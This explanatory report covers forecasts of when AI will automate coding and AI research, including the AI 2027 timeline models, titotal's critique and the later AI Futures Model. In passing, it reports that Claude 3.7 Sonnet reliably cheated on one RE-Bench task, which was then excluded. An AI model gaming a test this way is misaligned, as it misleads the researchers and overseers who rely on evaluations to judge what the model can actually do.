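Ramez Naam estimated a far larger gap in November 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI with horizons extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He took Google's data from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. When he matched the models, the extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. When he instead extrapolated the best performance available on 1 September, he got 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

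By contrast, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also acknowledged that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

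OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished without human help, shown in the first two rows below. The last two rows give rough horizons from fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of the two bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
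|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, so his figure for OpenAI is plausible. It is still a weak estimate because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Success rates also varied by type of work, with EconoTimes reporting 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

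Naam's post replies to three objections: the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for extrapolation, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some tasks may be impossible. The first matters because most of his large numbers come from converting one benchmark into another, not from horizons that METR measured. The second is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic has released less data of this kind and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

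Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests cannot succeed, perhaps because the necessary data does not exist. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the AI must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. For the model in the worked example, this would cut the 80% horizon from 22 minutes to about 4 minutes. METR checks its tasks for such faults, but researchers at work often ask for things without knowing whether they are possible.

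Much of the remaining gap could arise because the groups measure different people's time. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would need, METR's contractors might need 5 to 18 times as long for the same work. Naam's factor of 33 would then shrink to between about 2 and 7, which overlaps with Redwood Research's estimate. The 5-to-18 range comes from a small set of METR's own software problems and may not hold for research at OpenAI.

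The table is consistent with Naam's other claim, that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing far more slowly than the extrapolations. The implied 80% horizon barely changed between March and October, while the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR had found the two growing together. But OpenAI's researchers were also giving agents more long and high-level tasks as the year went on. If the tasks within each band also became harder, these success rates would understate how much the AI had improved.

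## The two timeline models published with AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a forecast of when AI would take over programming at a leading AI company. It relied heavily on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the company develops a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group knew of no good scenarios that followed AI development all the way through.

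Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Jonas Vollmer are members of the group, according to a reader's list on Astral Codex Ten. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also worked on the scenario. Lifland built the forecast with Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard student and part-time METR intern. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own estimates.

The forecast contains two models. The time-horizon extension model extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until those tasks are long enough. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from a test of AI research engineering and adds the time needed to acquire each ability the test leaves out. Lifland gave the second model considerably more weight because it estimates the time for each of those abilities separately.

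### Benchmarks and gaps

The starting point is RE-Bench, METR's collection of machine-learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, while the best AI result was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic set "saturation" at 1.5, roughly the average score they would expect from the best person on each task.

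They estimated when this would happen by fitting an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming that scores would eventually level off at about 2. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026, and the forecasters then adjusted that date by judgement. Lifland's 80% range for saturation was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench falls well short of a superhuman coder (SC). Lifland and Jurkovic listed the remaining gaps in order as milestones, each including all the earlier ones, so that the times could be added. The table gives the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

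| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete clearly specified projects that take people about a month, 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work with files totalling over 500,000 lines of code, up from 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
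| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters had data for the time-horizon and cost gaps, but estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. They disagreed most about the feedback gap. FutureSearch noted that AI agents checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts 3.4 times, so AI might do much worse when no score is available. Jurkovic found that AI's results on METR's messier tasks were 7 to 15 months behind those on cleaner ones. He expected about half of the feedback gap to have closed by the time AI could do very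 long projects. Lifland said AI had repeatedly surprised him on easily checked tasks while affecting real work less than he expected.

*Comments on AI 2027* also objects more generally that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, but accepted the warning because people once thought that playing chess well would take general intelligence. The model includes time for overlooked gaps, but the 5.5 months Lifland allows for them is only 13% of his total.

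### Adding AI's help with research

The simulation then shortens the total because AI speeds up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of the progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI would speed up only the algorithmic half:

pace of progress relative to 2024 = (speed-up of algorithmic research + 1) / 2

Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder (SC) would make algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast, which would make overall progress 4.75 times as fast. Jurkovic's median was 5.5 times. The speed-up starts small and grows exponentially as the AI closes the gaps.

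With Lifland's medians, the 42.5 months of progress take about 22 calendar months. If AI saturates RE-Bench around the end of 2026, roughly the middle of his range, the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in autumn 2028. The full simulation, with randomly drawn inputs, gave a median of December 2028.

### The time-horizon extension model

The simpler model starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The model's central estimate for the horizon's doubling time is 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its more recent figure of 3.5 months.

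The forecasters disagreed widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on real work and timed against the best people. He raised his figure to ten years, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback and its contractors are slower than a company's own engineers. His estimate therefore includes most of what the other model treats as separate gaps.

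Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and growth that slows down 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If *n* is the number of doublings needed, then before any help from AI:

months (exponential) = 4.5 × *n*

months (superexponential) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

A working year is 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings. The table applies the formulas to several requirements.

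| Required horizon | Doublings | Months if exponential | Months if superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

The forecasters' disagreement about the requirement matters much less if growth is superexponential. Raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 then delays the SC by only four months, compared with 31 months if growth is exponential.

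The model adds four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, applies the speed-up from AI's help, and subtracts about a month because companies have new models before the public does. With the other inputs at Lifland's medians, it gives January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth. A hand calculation with the same medians gives December 2026 and July 2028, since AI's help roughly halves the calendar time.

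### The published dates

The table gives the April 2025 medians for an SC, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

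Lifland and Jurkovic's models gave medians of 2027 or 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's personal median was 2030 because he thought the models' framework might be poor and that factors they omitted were more likely to delay a superhuman coder than to hasten it.

FutureSearch says in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that it added about a year for government intervention, geopolitical crises, setbacks at AI companies and the chance that companies would not make a superhuman coder their top priority. Allowing for government intervention does not quite match the forecast's stated assumptions, which rule out a government slowdown.

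### Where compute enters

Compute affects both models' forecasts mainly through the rate of progress. The models measure distance in months of progress at the 2024 rate, a unit that the AI Futures Project later acknowledged was implicitly a measure of effective compute. Neither model estimates how many FLOP a brain uses or sets a compute requirement.

If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Alexander derived from Epoch AI's measurements, each month of progress in the model is roughly 0.086 orders of magnitude of effective compute. With Lifland's medians, the extension model requires 41 months of progress if growth is superexponential and 77 if it is exponential, or about 3.5 and 6.6 orders of magnitude. Grok 3, xAI's model and the largest training run of early 2025, is estimated to have used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. From that starting point, an SC would take about 10^30 to 10^33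 effective FLOP with 2025 algorithms. In Epoch AI's GATE model, which starts from a figure ten times lower, full automation requires a run of 10^34. That milestone is much harder, though, because it includes physical work.

Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that compute would grow half as fast from 2029, because developers would struggle to keep raising their spending. They made a similar assumption about the human research workforce from about 2028. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that continued exponential growth at half the rate is implausible. The assumption has little effect on either model's median but matters more for the later dates in each range. When Lifland changed the compute schedule in May 2025, the extension model's median did not move and the other model's moved by two months.

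Compute also limits how many copies of the AI a company can run. Lifland later calculated that the number of copies and speed required of an SC amount to a 27,000-fold increase in labour (30 × 30^2), assuming that a worker ten times as fast is worth a hundred ordinary ones. He concluded that he should have estimated the cost and speed gap at 0.7 to 1.9 years, depending on the data used, instead of 6.9 months.

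### One argument, two directions

The benchmarks-and-gaps model moved Kokotajlo's forecast later and Lifland's earlier. The AI Futures Project has published both men's past median forecasts for AGI, which it defines as AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
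| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast from 2027 to 2028, citing the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as his main reason. According to this argument, much work would remain even after AI mastered the research benchmark. He said he probably found it convincing because other events had already shaped his intuitions, such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training).

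Lifland had expected AGI in 2035. In December 2024 he moved his estimate to 2032, because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI scored higher on RE-Bench than he would have guessed. In April 2025 he moved it to 2031, a year later than his median for a superhuman coder (SC).

The two men's medians started on either side of the model's estimate, and both moved towards it. They were eight years apart in mid-2024 and three years apart in April 2025. People should respond this way to an argument they find informative, but the convergence is weak evidence that the model is right, because both men were responding to it.

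### The curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the forecast. The AI Futures Project replied in December with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

Titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Starting from April 2025, the curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon by the start of 2029, or sooner once AI speeds up research. The starting horizon doesn't affect this calculation, so the date would be the same even if AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025.

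The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how hard the next doubling is depends on what AI can already do. For example, a horizon of one millisecond is about 20 doublings short of 15 minutes. On this reasoning, the next doubling from there would take about three years instead of 4.5 months, and an infinite horizon would be 30 years away.

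This deals with the nanosecond example, but the forecast still depends on the doubling time and the 10% reduction, which was largely arbitrary. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, reaching a ten-year horizon would take 51 months instead of 37. The April model fixed the reduction at 10%. Lifland made it uncertain in May, which moved the medians by only about a month.

The authors conceded that their original case for superexponential growth was underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given such growth more than a 45% chance. One of their arguments is that short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while very long ones depend on planning and correcting mistakes, skills that an AI can apply repeatedly.

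Lifland also checked the 10% figure against his own experience of coding. He estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be before calculating what his answers implied. His estimates for jumps of a few hours and a few weeks implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier, while those for jumps of weeks and years implied 30%. These estimates, which he did not consider strong evidence, suggest that the published curve speeds up too much at short horizons and too little at long ones.

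### The fit with past data

Titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025. The superexponential curve fitted METR's earlier results poorly. The calculation implied that AI had once slowed AI research, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates.

The forecasters traced much of the problem to a bug. Suppose AI makes algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder (SC) arrives. The published code set the halfway speed-up to the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1 back, giving 1.87. When the model is run backwards, the speed-up drops below 1 in the published version but never in the intended one.

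Correcting this error made the extension model's median about nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past data much better and the exponential curve fit worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that the good fit was largely luck, because nobody had tested the model on past data before publication.

Even a good fit would not have narrowed the forecast much. Titotal drew several curves that were defensible given METR's data, and their dates for an SC ranged from within a year to never. The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique. One new result also reveals little about the trend. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes in August 2025, up from 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon had doubled about every seven months if measured from Claude's release in February, but every four if measured from the forecast's publication in April.

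### RE-Bench and the published graph

Titotal argued that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, because the forecasters replaced the fitted curve with their own dates and then guessed the time horizon and doubling time AI would have by those dates. The forecasters largely agreed and blamed a lack of time, but they defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement when there is reason to think the trend will be misleading.

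The AI Futures Project had also publicised a graph of rising time horizons that did not come from either model. Lifland had intended to replace this simplified curve with real model output but ran out of time. The curve also had its own bug, which made it rise too fast in 2025. Kokotajlo and Alexander then cited new AI results that matched the curve as support for the forecast. The group apologised but pointed out that the real model had predicted lower horizons for 2025, so the same results would have looked like stronger evidence of fast progress on the right graph.

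### Whether to publish such a model

The deeper problem for titotal was that people might base life decisions on a model with neither strong theoretical support nor a record of successful predictions. Lifland answered that some decisions depend on a forecast even if nobody states one. Law school, for example, costs a lot at first and pays off over a career, so enrolling makes less sense if AGI will arrive soon. He thinks combining a flawed model with judgement is better than using judgement alone.

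That is a good reason to publish a model, but it does not show how much weight the model deserves. A reader of the response raised the omitted possibility that AI might need another technological breakthrough before it can work independently for long periods. Nobody knows how long that would take, so allowing for it would make the range of dates much wider and the chance of an SC in the next few years much smaller.

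### The corrections and Lifland's later date

Lifland had started revising both models before titotal's critique appeared, mostly in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the largest change in May 2025 was to how the models handle diminishing returns to research. In the new version, each doubling of the total research effort so far brings the same amount of progress, as in Davidson's takeoff model. This change delayed the SC by 13 months in the extension model and by eight in benchmarks-and-gaps. Lifland also made superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons instead of fixing its probability at the start, which delayed the SC by five months in the extension model.

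| Lifland's median for an SC | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

The bug that titotal found was still in the May version. With that bug also fixed, the extension model's median became November 2029, more than two years later than in April. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It called a change of this size normal in a young field, and noted that correcting Davidson's inputs had moved his model's date by about ten years.

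In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down ("downlift"). His earlier 2030 date, which is sometimes compared with the 2033 one, was his median for an SC, not for AGI.

### Did the group predict 2027?

When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for an SC was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Even the extension model, which gave Lifland's earliest date, left a 45% chance that an SC would arrive after 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* wrongly implied that the group had been confident that a milestone such as an SC or AGI would arrive in 2027.

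A comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the scenario's first footnote, which warned that the authors' medians were later than the dates in the story and said that the story showed roughly their single most likely outcome. Readers could easily miss the footnote and take the year in the title as a forecast. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a clearer explanation to the website. It also wrote to each publication about the errors, and reported in the comments on its clarification that only one had replied, denying that anything was wrong with its article.

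## Why the December 2025 AI Futures Model gave later dates

On 30 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its two April models with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which covers both the years before AI takes over coding and the progress that follows. With every input set to Lifland's median, it gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder (SC). The April time-horizon extension model, also run with his medians, had given January 2027.

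### Why the forecasters set the brain aside

Cotra, Davidson and the GATE team based their compute requirements on the brain. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used it to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, and neither has changed his date since.

By 2025, however, the group thought it had better evidence. METR had measured the length of tasks that AI models could complete, so forecasters could extrapolate from what AI did instead of guessing how much computation a mind needs. The group thought it was reasonable to extend METR's trend in task length for at least a few years. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. METR's data starts in 2019, so the rule supports extending the trend to about 2031. Many of the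 model's simulations run into the 2050s, and the forecasters acknowledge that such long extrapolations are more likely to go wrong.

The forecasters gave less weight to other methods. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question described the milestone. Revenue was more useful. The leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, and it was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world's output, by the end of 2031. But revenue trends change often, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

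### From a task horizon to a compute requirement

METR plots task horizons against release dates, while the AI Futures Model plots them against effective compute. According to one of its developers, in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the model simulates past progress as if people had done all the research, which gives an effective compute for each release date. It then extends the relationship between effective compute and task horizon until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder (AC), and uses the effective compute at that point as the requirement for AC.

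The result depends on the horizon an AC needs and on whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier:

orders of magnitude still needed = *k* × (1 − *d*^*n*) / (1 − *d*)

This is the formula from the April extension model, with effective compute in place of months. There are *n* doublings left, the next doubling takes *k* orders of magnitude of effective compute, and each later doubling takes *d* times as many as the one before. Growth is exponential if *d* is 1 and superexponential if *d* is smaller.

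The table shows the effect in years of progress at the late-2025 pace. It starts from an 80% horizon of half an hour and uses Lifland's median doubling time of 5.5 months. The last column uses the website's default *d* of 0.92. These are hand calculations that leave out AI's help with research and any slowdown in compute.

| Horizon an AC needs (working time) | Doublings left | Years if every doubling is equally hard | Years if each is 8% easier |
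|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.4 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 12.0 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 years | 15.3 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| 125 years | 18.9 | 8.7 | 4.5 |

The model's growth rate can be used to convert these years into compute. In the model, GPT-5 has about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier, so effective compute grows by about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, an AC with a 125-year horizon would need roughly 7.5 orders of magnitude more than the best models of late 2025. Starting from a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is about 10^34 effective FLOP, close to the run needed for full automation in GATE. The two models measure algorithmic progress differently and forecast different milestones, so the match means little, but it shows that dropping the brain comparison doesn't necessarily produce a much lower requirement.

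### How effective compute grows

The forecasters project training compute from expected investment and chip production. Software efficiency, the other part of effective compute, follows a formula that economists use for research in general:

yearly growth rate of efficiency = research effort / efficiency^*β*

The exponent *β* sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Research effort is the number of experiments a company can run, adjusted for their size, multiplied by its research taste, meaning how well it chooses experiments and learns from them. Thomas Kwa of METR, the first author of its time-horizon paper, summarised the details in the same discussion after meeting the developers:

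- The company divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders.
- Experiments need both compute and coding labour, and a large supply of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other.
- Extra coders bring diminishing returns. A hundred times as many coders are worth about as much as the original staff working ten times as fast.
- A researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher.

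In the model, AI speeds up software research by automating coding tasks. The share of tasks it can do rises with compute along an S-shaped curve, reaching 100% at the AC's compute requirement. The forecasters fit this curve to their estimate of how much AI already helps programmers. With Lifland's median inputs, AI was making software research only 1.1 times as fast at the end of 2025 as it would have been without AI.

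Once an AC exists, improvements in research taste drive most of the acceleration, because additional coders would mainly wait for experiments to finish. In most simulations, better software contributes more to progress towards AGI than larger training runs do.

### Where the five years came from

The AI Futures Project compared the new SC date with the one from the superexponential version of the April time-horizon model, because the new model's median inputs also give superexponential growth. This comparison gives a five-year delay. The exponential version had given September 2028, which would make the delay 3.25 years. The group divided the five-year delay as follows.

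| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly for task horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before an SC arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and human labour | 1 year |
| Including the compute used for experiments | 1 year |

The two years added by the new treatment of AI's help with research have two causes. First, the April model did not properly account for diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of software research and stayed at that level, the April model permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, an assumption the forecasters had not realised they were making. In the new model the gain fades. If *β* is 0.5, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate at first, but by the time software is four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, the growth rate is back to what it would have been without AI.

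The other cause of the later dates is that the new model gives much lower speed-ups to AI R&D before AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder (SC). The April model assumed that when AI was halfway to an SC in orders of magnitude of effective compute, it would also be halfway to an SC's speed-up on a logarithmic scale. The bug that titotal found in the April code explains about half of the difference, and a more cautious choice of curve explains the rest.

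In the April model, a superhuman coder (SC) could speed up algorithmic research without more computing power for experiments. The December model limits how much even unlimited coding labour can speed up research. The forecasters are very unsure where that limit lies, and their 90% interval for the maximum speedup is 2 to 201 times.

The forecasters say that these modelling improvements changed their views more than new evidence did. Their breakdown supports this, since they attribute only 0.6 years of the shift directly to AI's results. They added those 0.6 years because 80% task horizons had grown more slowly than they expected, but this leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at the 50% success rate. The later date therefore mostly corrects the April forecast and does not show that AI had slowed down.

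Part of the delay came from corrections the AI Futures Project had made several months earlier, which moved the April model's median to November 2029. With randomly drawn inputs, the new model's median is about five years later than the April model's original median, so a little under three years of the delay was new in December.

One reader commented that such a drastic change made them trust the group's forecasts less. That is reasonable, because the date moved five years without much new evidence, and further modelling changes could move it again. But several of the changes correct clear omissions, such as the fact that research gets harder and that experiments use computing power.

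### What Kokotajlo and Lifland expected

The two forecasters entered different inputs and then adjusted the results using their own judgement. The table combines dates from the model's announcement and the AI Futures Project's January clarification.

| Median date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| AC, from the model | late 2029 | late 2030 |
| AC, all things considered | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
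| TED-AI, all things considered | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland gave an AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. The model alone reached 90% in 2062. He went later mainly because the model might contain mistakes nobody had found. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April, and he now thought his date from then looked more accurate than the model's. This time he adjusted less than he otherwise would have, because the group had checked the new model more thoroughly. He also expected a shortage of training data to cause some delay, especially where AI-written text or exercises cannot replace human work. The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms.

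Lifland adjusted in the other direction for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work, choosing a date 1.5 years earlier than the model's. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy, which he thought could both speed up progress after an AC arrived.

Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model. His intuition was that an AC could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but he suspected it was wrong. He took seriously two possible obstacles: current AI models do not keep learning from experience as people do, and they need far more examples. He was unsure whether developers had to solve either problem before AI could automate research, since much larger versions of existing systems might be enough. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates.

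He kept the model's median and widened the range. He gave about a 9% chance of dramatic acceleration by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He said he would move his dates earlier if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it grew twofold or less.

### How much depends on the shape of the trend

The input *d*, the relative difficulty of successive doublings, has one of the largest effects on the AC date, but there is little data for estimating it. Kokotajlo tested it in the December announcement, and others have tested it on the website, which used Lifland's inputs when the model came out.

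| Inputs | Change | AC date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | None | late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's | Exponential growth | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's | Exponential growth, doubling every four months | 2030 |
| Website's | Each doubling only 1% easier | January 2040 |
| Website's | Exponential growth | 2042 |
| Website's | Doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 |

A critic got the 2042 date by changing only *d*. METR (2026) likewise warned, in a January note on the limits of time horizons, that changing this one input can move the AC date to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

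The exponential column of the earlier table implies a date of about 2034 for a 125-year requirement, eight years before the critic's result. The dates differ because the model assumes that growth in compute and human labour slows over time. If AI does not meet the requirement during the fast growth of the late 2020s, each further doubling takes longer than the last.

In the comments under its announcement, the AI Futures Project defended superexponential growth with a simple example. A person starts a task with no points and earns 10 an hour, while an AI starts with 20, because of its wide knowledge, and earns 5 an hour. The person catches up after 4 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI improves to 9 points an hour, its horizon rises to 20 hours, and at 9.9 it reaches 200 hours. At 10, the person never catches up. Steady improvement in the AI's rate therefore makes its horizon grow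 faster and faster.

One reader, a physicist, objected that neither people nor AI models keep earning points at a constant rate. Tests show that extra computing time helps less and less until it stops helping. The group conceded that straight lines were too simple but said that curved ones gave the same general result. The physicist also argued that an AI can surpass people without an infinite horizon. A programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing code does ten years of coding, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks already exceeds what any one person could do. Another reader replied that some tasks would take people forever, as many human tasks would a field mouse, and that an AI that could do them would have an infinite horizon by definition.

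In practice, the horizon might also stay finite because an AI can make mistakes it cannot undo. If the chance of such a mistake is a constant 0.1% for each hour the task would take a human, the AI's chance of finishing falls to 80% for tasks of about 223 hours, however clever it is. It would have to keep reducing its error rate to complete longer tasks as reliably.

The group accepted that an exponential trend with a lower requirement for an AC was a reasonable view. In the earlier table, a one-month requirement is met in 3.8 years with exponential growth, and a 125-year requirement is met in 4.5 years with superexponential growth, so the two views can give similar dates. The 2042 date assumes exponential growth and a requirement of more than a century. Kokotajlo raised a similar doubt about his own 2034 result, because someone who believes in exponential growth would probably interpret long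 horizons differently and choose another requirement.

A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* went further, saying that the arguments for superexponential growth concern how METR's measure responds to better AI. They give no reason to think that AI will improve faster or that coding will take less capability to automate. If the horizon rises steeply only because of how METR defines it, an AC should not arrive any sooner. Lifland answered that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do a coder's job. This does not settle the matter, because nobody knows which horizon an AC needs. The forecasters choose it by judgement, and they could as easily choose a higher one for a faster-rising measure.

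Another commenter questioned using effective compute at all, arguing that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, tracked time slightly better than it tracked cumulative investment, so METR's trend might stay straight even if investment slowed. Others cited a comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues (2013), which found that costs tracked cumulative production slightly better than time. Kokotajlo asked why, if a massive change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change would not bend it. This is a good reason to include compute, but it leaves open how much the trend should bend.

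### Why nobody knows the required horizon

Lifland's median requirement was 125 years of human work, which the website rounded to 130. Kokotajlo's was lower, and he agreed with Kwa that 125 years was "complete overkill" for automating most coding. Kwa thought even three years was too much. The physicist suggested that one month at an 80% success rate might be enough.

The range is so wide partly because METR's tasks do not require the years of unwritten knowledge that programmers at an AI company have about its code and goals. One way to allow for this is to require a much longer horizon on METR's tasks than the real work would take. However, METR mostly tests models with basic scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. A reader suggested that an AI able to build better scaffolding for itself could divide up projects far longer than its measured horizon.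 Lifland said it would be reasonable to lower the horizon requirement a bit for this reason, though METR had since tried better scaffolding.

A deeper problem, according to METR's January note, is that a three-year horizon is ambiguous. It could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but METR has no tasks in which the AI deals with a person over several exchanges, so its measurements cannot distinguish between these meanings. The AI Futures Project extrapolates to a hypothetical extended version of METR's task set, so its requirement refers to tasks that nobody has written.

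METR considered its 2026 measurements reliable up to 16 hours. A one-month requirement is about ten times that length, and a 125-year requirement is more than 15,000 times. The AI Futures Model also relies on 80% horizons, which METR calculated mainly as a check on its 50% figures. Because METR fits one simple curve to all of an AI model's results, getting better at very hard tasks can shorten that model's 80% horizon.

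Kokotajlo listed several of these weaknesses himself and said he was "quite nervous" about relying so heavily on METR's trend. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers, but no series of good measurements existed.

### A simpler model without task horizons

Kwa tested how much the forecast depends on these choices by building a smaller model, which he published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took him about 15 hours. It uses the same type of formula for software progress but replaces the task horizon with a direct link between effective compute and the share of AI research that AI can do:

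share automated = 1 / (1 + (*E*half / *E*)^*v*)

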